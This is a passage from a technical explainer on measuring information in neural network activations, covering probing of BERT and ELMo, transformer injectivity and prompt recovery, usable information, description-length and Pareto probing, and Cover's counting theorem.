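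| Korean | 295,899 | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 3.17 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 2.73 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 3.23 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

English part-of-speech tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits. The best probe on BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and the best probe on fastText left 0.39, so BERT's estimated gain over fastText is 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy. Even the largest gain for tags, in Korean, is below 9%. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the word alone mostly determines its tag, and that part-of-speech tagging is a poor task for studying how a network handles context. Dependency labels depend more on context, and the gain for them is positive in every language, but it is only 12%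 of the entropy in English and below 5% in five of the others.

Six of the gains for tags are below zero, though Telugu's only just. A negative gain is impossible in theory, so these figures expose the error in the estimates. Subtracting one probe's loss from the other's gives

estimated gain = true gain + gap of the fastText probe − gap of the BERT probe

The true gain in Turkish is at least zero, so the probe on BERT must have missed at least 0.13 bits of information that the activations held. That is over a third of the 0.36 bits of uncertainty the probe left. A shortage of training data can't fully explain such errors, because Finnish has a negative gain with more than 160,000 training words, while Marathi has a positive one with fewer than 3,000 (although its test set has only 412 words). The positive gains must contain errors of the same kind, and the method doesn't show how large they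 are.

A second set of context-free vectors in the experiment shows the same problem more clearly. These vectors began as random numbers, one list per word, and changed only as the probe trained. In principle they hold the same information as the fastText vectors, because either set identifies the word. But in Tamil, the probe left 0.47 bits of uncertainty with fastText and 1.57 with the other vectors, and its accuracy fell from 89% to 64%. If a word was missing from the training data, its vector is still random, so the probe can only guess.

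### Do different sentences get different activations?

Pimentel and colleagues considered it a mild assumption that every sentence gets its own activations. There are more possible lists of real numbers than sentences, in the sense that we can number all the sentences 1, 2, 3 and so on, but not all the lists. So the assumption could hold, but it doesn't follow that it holds for a given network. A network whose weights are all zero gives every sentence the same activations, and real networks contain many operations that can turn different inputs into the same output, such as averaging over words or rescaling a list of numbers to a standard size.

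A toy network shows why such operations need not cause collisions. Suppose a prompt is two digits, x and y, and the network computes x + wy, where w is its only weight. This function maps infinitely many points of the plane to each output, but only 100 points are prompts. If w is ½, the prompts (1, 0) and (0, 2) collide, since both give 1. Two prompts with different values of y collide for exactly one value of w, and two prompts that differ only in x never collide. The 100 prompts make 4,950 pairs, so at most 4,950 values of w cause any collision, and a w drawn at random from a continuous range causes none with probability one.

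*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models. The models are not invertible for arbitrary numerical inputs, but they are invertible if the inputs must be sequences of real tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads).

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, extended the reasoning from the toy example to transformers, the architecture behind BERT and most later language models. "Injective" means that different inputs always get different outputs. They studied the final layer's activations for the last token of a prompt, in models that read text from left to right.

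The squared distance between two prompts' activations is a function of the model's weights, built from operations that are *real-analytic*, meaning that near any point a power series gives their exact value. The distance is therefore real-analytic too, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, like a curve drawn on a plane. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by giving one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token or in length, they choose weights that make the final activations record that token and its position. If the prompts differ earlier, they make one attention head, a component that copies information from other tokens, draw almost entirely on the first mismatch. A model with a maximum prompt length has only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights that give any pair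 the same activation also form a set with no volume. Random initial weights avoid that set with probability one.

Nikolaou and colleagues show that the model is still injective with probability one after any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. They treat each step as a function from old weights to new ones. This function can stretch and bend the space of weights, but outside a negligible set it can't flatten a region that has volume into one that has none.

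The theorem doesn't cover BERT, which reads in both directions. The method may well extend to BERT, since its operations are smooth too, but the 2020 assumption remains unproven for that network. Taken literally, the assumption is false, because BERT replaces characters outside its vocabulary with a single "unknown" symbol, so two sentences that differ only in such characters give it the same input. These cases matter very little to the argument about parts of speech.

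A theorem about real numbers might also fail on a computer that rounds them, so Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions directly. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, program code and a mixed collection, and compared the last token's activations for every pair, about 5 billion comparisons. They counted any distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none in any model at any layer they examined. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. By their count, this gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again with no collisions. The prompts they tested are still a tiny fraction of all possible prompts.

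In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, Von Strauss (2025) found no collisions in models from the Llama 3 and Qwen families, either in full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. A small number appeared at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. The pairs of prompts that were hardest to tell apart also came closer together as prompts grew longer. He stresses that the guarantee about training concerns an idealised optimiser, without the low-precision updates and the clipping of weights or gradients that are common in practice. His formal results also don't cover networks with the ReLU activation function, which has a sharp corner and so isn't real-analytic. However, Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed 18 well-known language models and found that all of them use real-analytic functions.

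### Getting the sentence back

Even if an inverse exists, we may not be able to compute it. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore built SIPIT, a procedure that recovers a prompt from its activations at one layer. The model reads from left to right, so the activations at the first position depend only on the first token. SIPIT runs candidate tokens through the model until it finds the one whose activations match. It then fixes that token and searches for the second in the same way. In the worst case, the number of trials is the prompt length times the vocabulary size, but following the gradient of the mismatch finds the right token much sooner.

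SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour. SIPIT also recovered every token from quantised versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which store each weight in 4 bits, and tried on average less than 0.22% of the vocabulary for each token.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran the released code on 100 ten-token prompts and also recovered all of them. Their own method searches among arbitrary vectors and converts the result to a real token only at the end. It recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly, and 97.5% when allowed twice as many search steps and five times as many candidate tokens.

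Privacy should be judged against the unrestricted reader, because an attacker who intercepts the activations can use as much computation as they like. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that companies should protect stored activations as carefully as the text itself. But the attacker in these experiments has a copy of the model, runs it repeatedly, and sees the activations at every position. The theorem implies that the activations at the last position identify the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of recovering the prompt from that position alone to future work.

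### What a successful probe can still show

The theorem implies that a probe's success cannot show that the network added information about the word to what was already in the sentence. If the success shows only that the network preserved this information, it is not good evidence of what training achieved.

Information can survive in a model's activations without affecting its answer. Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and ended each with the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox, so that the next word was always "dog". The final activations still differed for every passage. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to the model's output, under the same conditions. Even the probabilities that a model gives to the possible next words would then identify the entire prompt. If containing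 information about something were enough to represent it, those probabilities would represent the topic, grammar and spelling of the entire prompt.

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that injectivity gives probing a sound foundation, because a probe's failure can't mean that the information is missing. This is true for any fact that the prompt determines. But by the same argument, a probe's success can't be a discovery that the network contains the information, since that was certain in advance.

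The theorem doesn't show whether the network has changed the information's form, because it treats every invertible recoding alike. The plain code and the difference code hold the same two bits, but a linear reader can use only the difference code to tell whether the bits differ. BERT might change the form of grammatical information in a similar way.

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) starts from this point to study whether language models represent options they don't choose. Sion's prompts describe a small environment with several routes, so the text already determines where the unchosen routes lead. A probe on the activations therefore has to beat a baseline that uses only the text and the model's choice. His preregistered probe, tested once on 293 matched pairs of environments, scored 0.020 against the baseline's 0.195. Without the baseline, a higher probe score could have been mistaken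 for evidence that the model had looked ahead.

### A reader who is still learning

By the measure of mutual information, the sentence "The capital of France is" contains full information about the next word, because the measure assumes an ideal reader who already knows that the answer is Paris. A probe starts without that knowledge and has to learn from a limited number of labelled examples. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, rebuilt the measure around a reader that learns from limited data. Both had co-written the 2020 argument, and they now held that it was counterintuitive because it left out the data a probe learns from.

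Their reader is a Bayesian learner, which starts with a family of possible models and a prior, a probability for each model before seeing any data. It updates these probabilities on N labelled examples and then predicts new ones. *Bayesian mutual information* is the number of bits by which the activations reduce the learner's loss:

Bayesian information = loss without the activations − loss with the activations

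Both losses are measured against the true frequencies of the tags, so a learner can't raise its score by being confident and wrong.

Pimentel and Cotterell prove that the data-processing inequality fails for such a learner, using an example about subtracting a mean. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a count y varies randomly around a mean of 20, and an event happens with probability 1/(1 + e^−(y − 20)), so it becomes likelier as the count rises. When y is 22, the probability is 0.88. A learner that knows this rule but not the mean, and thinks 20 and 24 equally likely, averages 0.88 and 0.12 and predicts 0.5. If it receives y − 20 instead, which is 2, it correctly predicts 0.88.

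Subtracting 20 is invertible, so an ideal reader gains nothing from it. The learner gains because whoever chose to subtract 20 already knew the mean, and the learner doesn't have to estimate it. A trained language model can help a probe in the same way. Its weights reflect a great deal of text that the probe never sees, and the probe benefits from regularities in that text through the activations, without having to learn them from its own few examples.

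Information can also make a learner's predictions worse. Suppose two fair coins are independent, but a learner with no data gives them a ⅔ probability of matching. Its average loss on the second coin is 1 bit before it sees the first and ½ log₂(3/2) + ½ log₂ 3, or about 1.08 bits, afterward. The first coin therefore gives the learner about −0.08 bits of information about the second. The mutual information between the coins is zero, and mutual information can never be negative.

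With unlimited data, if the learner's family of models includes the true relationship, Bayesian information converges to mutual information under standard conditions, and BERT again holds no more information than the sentence. If the family doesn't include it, the limit is the usable information for that family. Pimentel and Cotterell therefore look at the whole curve of Bayesian information against the amount of data, and at how fast it rises. They consider it arbitrary to limit probes to linear functions, and limit the number of examples instead.

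They drew such curves for English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, using probes with up to two hidden layers and 50 training set sizes, from a single example to the whole collection. They compared three contextual models, BERT and its relatives RoBERTa and ALBERT, with fastText and with a fixed random vector for each word. For English part-of-speech tags, the curve for random vectors rose slowly but came close to fastText's when there was enough data, as it should if both hold the same information. ALBERT was the most informative in English for a given amount of data, while in the other three languages multilingual BERT was about as informative as fastText.

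With very few examples of English dependency labels, the three contextual models gave negative information, meaning that a probe given their activations predicted worse than one that ignored them and relied on how often each label occurred. Pimentel and Cotterell attribute this to overfitting. The activations are long lists of numbers and the prior was weak, so the learner could fit patterns that held only in those few examples. fastText gave positive information even with so few examples.

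These negative values partly reflect the learner used in the experiment. A full Bayesian learner averages its predictions over all the models it still considers possible. That calculation was infeasible for these probes, so Pimentel and Cotterell kept only the single most probable setting of the weights. Averaging or a stronger prior might have made the learner less easily misled. The curves measure how quickly one kind of learner can extract grammar from each set of activations, so a BERT layer that looks harmful to this learner at ten examples could be useful to another.

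## An encrypted message, and ways to measure how easily information can be read out

Pimentel and Cotterell limited how much data their reader had seen. A reader can also be limited in what it can compute. Suppose an army intercepts a long enemy message encrypted with a 128-bit key. In principle, it could try all 2¹²⁸ keys. Nearly every wrong key would produce gibberish, so a key that produced readable orders would almost certainly be the right one. The encrypted message therefore has high mutual information with the enemy's plans. But no computer can try that many keys, so the message is useless to the army without the key.

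Xu and colleagues use this example to argue for a measure of information that accounts for the reader's limits. Cryptographers already judge most ciphers by what an attacker with limited computing power could do. The exception is a cipher with a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Every message of that length is then a possible decryption, so even an attacker with unlimited computing power learns nothing from the encrypted text about what the message says.

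### Usable information

Xu and colleagues start with a class of readers, V. Each reader in V takes an input and returns a probability for every possible value of Y. Its loss is its average surprise, in bits, at the true value. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest loss that readers in V can reach or approach when they see X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest when they see nothing. Usable information is the difference:

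I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The class V must always allow a reader to ignore its input, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. Otherwise, unlike mutual information, it can differ between the two directions. With RSA encryption, for example, anyone can encrypt a message using the public key, but no one knows a feasible way to recover the message without the private key. So for readers with realistic computing power, the message has a lot of usable information about the encrypted text, but the encrypted text has almost none about the message.

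The two codes for a pair of random bits, (a, b) and (a, a XOR b), show the same effect on a small scale. The target is still whether a and b differ. Let V be the class of logistic regression models, the usual linear probes for a yes-or-no label. Each model computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c from the two entries of the code, x₁ and x₂, and gives "differ" the probability 1/(1 + e^−s). Its loss is log₂(1 + e^−s) when a and b differ and log₂(1 + e^s) when they match.

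On the plain code, write s₀₀ for the score of (0, 0), and so on. The average loss is

¼ [log₂(1 + e^s₀₀) + log₂(1 + e^s₁₁) + log₂(1 + e^−s₀₁) + log₂(1 + e^−s₁₀)]

The function log₂(1 + e^z) curves upward, so the average of its values at four points is at least its value at the average point. Here the four points, s₀₀, s₁₁, −s₀₁ and −s₁₀, average to zero because s₀₀ + s₁₁ and s₀₁ + s₁₀ both equal w₁ + w₂ + 2c. The loss is therefore at least log₂(1 + e⁰) = 1 bit. A reader with all weights at zero reaches this minimum by always giving "differ" a probability of ½. A reader that gets no input also has a loss of 1 bit, so the plain code has 0 bits of usable information for logistic regression.

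On the difference code, a reader can put a weight w on the second entry and set c to −w/2. Its loss is then log₂(1 + e^(−w/2)) in all four cases. This is about 0.01 bits when w is 10, and it approaches zero as w grows. The difference code therefore has 1 bit of usable information.

The figure of 0 bits is compatible with the 75% accuracy that a linear threshold can reach on the plain code, because the loss in bits depends on confidence as well as accuracy. A logistic reader with weights of 2 and 2 and c = −1 favours the right answer in three of the four cases. Its scores for (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are −1, 1, 1 and 3. It loses 0.45 bits in each of the first three cases, but in the last it gives the wrong answer a probability of 95% and loses 4.40 bits. Its average loss is 1.44 bits, compared with 1 bit for a coin flip.

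Some linear readers do get usable information from the plain code. One example is a threshold unit that attaches a fixed probability to each of its two answers. The best such unit answers "match" only for (0, 0), where it is always right, and "differ" in the other three cases, where it is right two times in three. If its probabilities reflect those rates, its loss is ¾ × 0.92 = 0.69 bits, which leaves 0.31 bits of usable information.

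| Reader class | Usable bits, plain code | Usable bits, difference code |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0 | 1 |
| One threshold unit with a fixed probability for each answer | 0.31 | 1 |
| Two threshold units and a third that combines them | 1 | 1 |
| Unrestricted | 1 | 1 |

Logistic regression and the single threshold unit both divide the four points with one straight line, but they give different results for the plain code. So "linear" does not quite fully describe a reader class.

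Changing the plain code into the difference code raises the usable information for logistic regression from 0 bits to 1, while the mutual information remains 1 bit. The data-processing inequality still holds, because it concerns readers that can do the recoding themselves. It also holds for usable information if every reader in V is still in V when the recoding is added as a first step. Logistic regression can absorb any linear recoding, such as a fixed shuffle of pixels, into its weights, but it can't compute XOR, which isn't linear. If a is a one-bit key and b is an encrypted bit, a XOR b is the decrypted bit, so logistic regression gets no usable information about the decrypted bit even when it has both the key and the encrypted bit.

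Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, used the measure to compare people and machines as readers of the same text. They analysed over six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace, and measured how well one language model could predict from each listing's text whether another would select the product. The information the predicting model could use rose by 0.143 bits after the release of ChatGPT, over 40% of the largest possible rise. A study with human participants found little or no change in the information that people could use. Frey and Ethayarajh caution that training isn't guaranteed to find the best reader in a class as large as a language model's. The estimate therefore also depends on how well training worked.

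### Counting the bits needed to send the labels

Usable information is measured with the best reader in a class, however hard that reader is to find. A class of large networks might include one that tags every word correctly because it has memorised the vocabulary. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* measures the difficulty of finding a good reader by treating a probe as a means of communication. Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible.

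If Alice and Bob share a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, an efficient code can send that label in −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit when p is ½, 0.015 bits when p is 0.99 and 6.6 bits when p is 0.01. Without a probe, sending one of 45 equally likely tags takes log₂ 45, or 5.49, bits.

Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the code length must include the bits he needs to get one. In the *online code*, Alice and Bob agree on the probe's design, random starting weights and training procedure, so they will train identical probes from the same labels. Voita and Titov had 950,028 labelled words for training their probes, and the procedure begins with the first 0.1% of these labels, about 950. Alice has no trained probe yet, so she sends these at 5.49 bits each, or about 5,200 bits in all.

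Both of them now train a probe on those 950 labels and the matching activations. Alice uses its probabilities to encode the next 950 labels, and Bob uses his identical probe to decode them. They then train a new probe on all 1,900 labels and use it for the next 1,900. They continue until they have sent 0.8%, 1.6%, 3.2%, 6.25%, 12.5%, 25% and 50% of the labels. The last probe trains on half of the labels and encodes the other half. The total length is

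length = (labels in first block) × log₂ K − Σ log₂ (probability of each later label)

where K is the number of possible labels and each probability comes from a probe trained only on earlier blocks. A probe that learns quickly makes the early blocks cheap. On layer 1 of ELMo, the whole message took 96 kilobits, or about a tenth of a bit per label, and the first 950 labels alone account for about a twentieth of it.

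Voita and Titov also used a *variational code*, in which Alice sends the probe's weights along with the labels. If a weight's exact value matters little, she can send it less precisely, using fewer bits. The method removes units whose weights take more bits to send than they save in encoding the labels. Starting with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, it kept 55 and 35 units to predict the real tags from layer 1, compared with 272 and 260 for random tags.

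The random tags come from Hewitt and Liang's control task. These are the results for a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, where layer 0 is ELMo's context-free word vectors:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Online code, real tags (kilobits) | Online code, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
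| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0 the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, because a word's random tag depends only on which word it is. But the probe needed many more examples to learn the random tags, so the code for them was 75% longer. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of the ten probe settings that Voita and Titov tried, but the code for the real tags was shorter in all ten.

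Code length was also more stable than accuracy across random seeds. With one seed, the probe was more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2, and with another it was the other way round, but the code was clearly shorter for layer 1 throughout. Selectivity, by contrast, was higher for layer 2. This is probably because any easy way of predicting the tag shortens the code, including using the word's identity, which Hewitt and Liang thought was easier to read from layer 1. Subtracting the code length for the real tags from that for the random ones, as selectivity does with accuracy, gives 419 kilobits for layer 1 and 602 for layer 2, which puts layer 2 ahead again. The disagreement is therefore about whether to discount memorising, which a better code can't settle.

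In a second comparison, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's word vectors but replaced all the weights above them with random ones. They used a larger collection of sentences, so these code lengths are not comparable with the earlier ones.

| Task | Accuracy, trained / random layer 1 (%) | Word vectors only (kilobits) | Trained layer 1 (kilobits) | Random layer 1 (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 / 95.7 | 462 | 192 | 294 |
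| Type of phrase | 86.4 / 77.6 | 1,149 | 570 | 1,081 |
| Grammatical relation | 94.0 / 90.3 | 175 | 74 | 106 |
| Semantic role (who did what to whom) | 91.9 / 84.4 | 381 | 212 | 365 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 92.9 / 90.7 | 60 | 51 | 65 |

For parts of speech, accuracy differs by only 2.1 points between trained and random weights, but the code is 53% longer with random weights. If neither network loses information about the sentence, the extra bits reflect how much harder the tags are to learn from the random network. For semantic roles, the random layers barely shorten the code compared with word vectors alone, while the trained layer nearly halves it. The results for the last task are less clear. The online code is longer with random layers than with word vectors alone, and the variational code on layer 2 is slightly shorter for the random network (54.3 kilobits) than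 for the trained one (56.8).

### Reporting the whole curve

Description length combines a probe's errors and how hard the probe is to learn into one number. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) instead keeps accuracy and complexity separate. Pimentel had also led the earlier argument that BERT's representation of a sentence contains no more information than the sentence itself, and *Pareto Probing* accepts that maximising accuracy reveals nothing about the network. But minimising complexity doesn't work either, because the simplest probes can use little beyond a word's identity and so do best with a code that only identifies the word.

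The alternative is to train many probes and plot each one's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is *Pareto optimal* if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto-optimal probes for a network form a curve. The area under this curve, called the *hypervolume*, summarises it in one number. Pimentel and colleagues recommend always showing the curve as well, because a single number doesn't show the trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

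They measured a linear probe's complexity by the rank of its weight matrix, which is the number of independent weighted sums it computes, and by the matrix's nuclear norm, which measures its overall size. For probes with hidden layers, they shuffled all the labels at random and measured how many the probe could memorise. Unlike in a control task, two occurrences of the same word can get different labels, and the probe is scored on its training data, so the score reflects only memorisation.

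On part-of-speech tagging, with the nuclear norm as the measure of complexity, both fastText's word vectors and the identity code, which only identifies words, beat BERT at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. That seems surprising if BERT has learned more about grammar. The method favours the identity code in one respect, because its word vectors are trained along with the probe but the norm covers only the probe's weight matrix. Pimentel and colleagues mainly attribute the result to the task, since looking up each word in a table built from the training data already tags 86% of English words correctly.

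They therefore tried a harder task, predicting the dependency edges between a sentence's words. The hypervolumes below use memorising of shuffled labels as the measure of complexity:

| Language | BERT | fastText | Random vector for each word | Word identity, learned with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| English | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Finnish | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
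| Marathi | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Turkish | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

BERT is now ahead in every language except Marathi, which has very little training data. So the ranking of BERT and fastText depends on the task as well as on the measure of complexity, since activations can make one grammatical fact easier to read without doing the same for another.

### Who chooses the reader?

All these measures depend on a choice of reader, which Pimentel and colleagues raised as an objection to description length. To send a probe's weights, Alice and Bob must first agree on a prior, which gives every possible probe a probability. A probe with a prior probability of ½ takes 1 bit to send, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10. A researcher can therefore give almost any probe a short code by choosing a suitable prior. The online code has no explicit prior, but the agreed design and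 training procedure have a similar effect because they determine which patterns a probe learns quickly.

Voita and Titov's two codes gave similar results, and their conclusions held across ten probe settings, which is good evidence that the findings were not accidents of tuning. But all ten probes had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. A very different probe might rank the layers differently, as the XOR example shows. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) make a similar point about comparing networks, that two representations may appear distinct with a rigid probe and identical with a more flexible one.

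Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoid probes because of this dependence. They object that probe losses vary with the probe and its target, and can violate the data-processing inequality. They instead compress groups of activations into a small set of discrete codes and measure the mutual information between the codes. But the compressor is also a trained network, and its design and training determine which distinctions survive, so the results depend on the choice of compressor instead of the choice of probe. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore interpret only comparisons within one setting, not absolute values. Xu and colleagues, however, intend their measure to violate the inequality, so that it can rise when processing makes information easier to read out.

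The network's architecture may justify the choice of linear probes. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu argue that these probes suit transformers because every later component that reads a layer's activations begins by applying a linear map to them. These components are the attention heads, the feedforward layers and the final step that produces the output probabilities. The first operation of the next component could therefore also extract any information that a linear probe recovers.

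This is a good reason to care about linear readability, but a network can also read information in ways that a linear probe can't. A feedforward layer applies a nonlinear function after its linear map, so it can compute XOR from the plain code. Many of the probes in the study read layers well before the end of the network, so many such operations are still to come. Networks also don't have to store information linearly. Pimentel and colleagues cite a finding that BERT often encodes a word's position along a spiral. A linear probe may therefore miss information that the network can read. When a linear probe succeeds, it shows only that the network could read the information in one step if it had suitable weights.

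Sobotka and colleagues tested three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, on games with hidden information. The hidden fact was an opponent's fixed strategy in a repeated game with two actions, another player's card in simplified poker, and either a secret word or the identity of the player who didn't know it in a word game. Linear probes read the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its action. In four of five tests, they recovered the hidden fact more accurately than the model did when asked directly. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers compared the activations with the model's own word vectors instead of training a probe.

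They also trained the same kind of linear reader on the raw game information in the prompt. It did nearly as well as the probe only at predicting the opponent's strategy, which is nearly the same as counting past actions. It stayed near chance for the opponent's type and for the Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone), both of which are nonlinear functions of the information in the prompt. The models had therefore made these facts linearly readable, much as recoding (a, b) into (a, a XOR b) makes the XOR linearly readable. Nonlinear probes and a description-length analysis supported the same conclusions.

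But the models often failed to act on the information the probes recovered. In the two-action games, the best reply to the strategy decoded by the probe would have earned a higher payoff than the model's own play in about 95% of games. For Llama, it would have achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement over the model's own play. Sobotka and colleagues then added the probe's weights to the activations to change the model's belief about its opponent. In the two-action games, this moved the model's choices toward those it made against such an opponent in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. In poker, the result for gpt-oss stayed near chance. Information could be one linear step away from the next component and still have little effect on the action.

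## Recovering a scene from the features of vision models: why a linear readout can succeed without learning

Linear probes are appealing partly because they are weak. A weighted sum can't compute XOR from the plain code, for example. But how much a linear probe can do depends on how many activations it reads, and modern networks have hundreds or thousands per layer. The linear probe on ELMo learned 71% of Hewitt and Liang's random tags, so when a linear probe reads a fact from a layer, the layer hasn't necessarily done the difficult part.

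### How many labellings can a linear rule reproduce?

Suppose there are N inputs, each with a list of d activations, and each input belongs to one of two classes. There are 2ᴺ ways to assign the classes. The American information theorist Thomas Cover counted how many of them a linear threshold rule can reproduce without error. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gave the count for a rule with d weights and a threshold of zero:

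C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

where (n choose i) is the number of ways to pick i things from n. Several mathematicians had proved the formula before him, but it now carries his name. It assumes that the inputs are in general position, meaning that no d of them happen to be linearly dependent.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one input at a time. Every labelling that a rule could reproduce before still works with the new input in at least one class. It works with the new input in either class exactly when some dividing plane passes through the new point, because a tiny tilt then puts the point on whichever side we like. Forcing the plane through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are C(N, d−1) such labellings, and

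C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1)

When N is no larger than d, the formula gives 2ᴺ, the number of all possible labellings. A probe usually adds a constant to its weighted sum, which works like one more activation that always equals 1. So with d activations and a constant, a linear rule can reproduce any labelling of up to d + 1 inputs in general position.

In the plain code for two bits, each of the four inputs has two activations and a constant, so a linear rule can reproduce C(4, 3) = 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings, all except XOR and its opposite. If each input also gets a third activation, chosen at random, the inputs are still in general position with probability one, and since 4 = 3 + 1, a linear rule can reproduce all 16 labellings. XOR is now linearly readable, even though the random numbers have nothing to do with it.

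Cover also showed that a rule with d weights has an even chance of fitting random labels on 2d inputs. A probe on 768 activations, a common size for vision networks, has 769 weights including the constant, so it can fit any labels on 769 examples and has an even chance of fitting random labels on 1,538.

Researchers normally score a probe on inputs it has not seen, where the ability to fit arbitrary labels doesn't help. Cover called a new input ambiguous if some of the rules that fit the training examples put it in one class and others put it in the other. By his formula, about 96% of new inputs are ambiguous with 769 weights and 1,538 randomly labelled examples, and about a third are even with four examples per weight. So his count explains why a linear probe can do well on its training data, but not why a probe on an untrained network would do well on new inputs.

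### Random features

Cover noted that his count also holds after any fixed nonlinear processing of the inputs. For example, if we list x² and y² alongside a point's coordinates x and y, a linear rule can separate the inside of a circle from the outside. A network's hidden layer also applies fixed nonlinear functions to its inputs, even if its weights are random. When the weights are random, machine-learning researchers call the layer's outputs random features.

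Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, build on a 2007 result by Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht about these features. Take a quantity we want to read from a picture, such as how far left an object is. Suppose it equals a weighted average over all the random features we might have drawn, with weights that aren't too large. If we draw d features and average only those, with the same weights, we get an estimate of the quantity, much as a poll of d voters estimates an election result. For k quantities, the estimate's squared error, averaged over inputs and over draws of the features, satisfies

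average squared error ≤ k K² R² / d

where K is the largest value any feature takes and R limits the typical size of the weights. R is small for quantities that change smoothly with the input and large for ones that change abruptly. With the made-up values k = 2, K = 1 and R = 3, a thousand random features are enough for an average squared error of 0.018.

The estimate is a weighted sum of the features, so a linear probe could compute it, and it works on new pictures as well as on the training ones. Only the weights depend on the quantity, so enough untrained random features make any sufficiently smooth quantity linearly readable. The theorem shows only that good weights exist. Fitting a probe still requires finding them from labelled examples, which gets harder as the number of features grows.

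### Being readable and being dominant

Many researchers interpret a successful linear probe through the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of activations. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the hypothesis's popularity to a 2022 paper and count 612 papers that used the term by December 2025. Kutluozen and colleagues point out that a probe can succeed when the activations vary mainly along the directions it reads, but also when those directions account for a tiny part of the variation and the rest comes from many other things.

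To separate the two, they define a *linear world model*. Let z(x) be the factors behind a picture x, such as the positions of the objects in it, rescaled so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Let f(x) be the network's activations. We can always write

f(x) = W z(x) + μ + ε(x)

where W is a fixed matrix of weights, μ is a constant list, and ε(x) is a remainder that is uncorrelated with the factors. The network is a linear world model of those factors, with residual level σ², if the variance of the remainder is at most σ² times the variance of W z(x). At σ² = 0.25, the factors account for at least 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance in the activations. Kutluozen and colleagues mean only this by the phrase, and don't offer it as a general account of how a network represents the world.

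They propose three tests. An ordinary probe's score is its *forward R²*, the share of the variance in the factors that a linear function of the activations explains. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The *reverse R²* is the share of the variance in the activations that a linear function of the factors explains. Suppose a layer stores 12 factors in 12 of its 768 activations, and the other 756 have the same variance but are unrelated to the factors. The forward R² is 1, but the reverse R² is 12/768, or about 0.016.

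The reverse R² can be below 1 even when alignment is perfect. The activations' first twelve principal components are the twelve perpendicular directions along which they vary most. Twelve factors can't explain more variance than these components do, so Kutluozen and colleagues also report the reverse R² as a share of this maximum.

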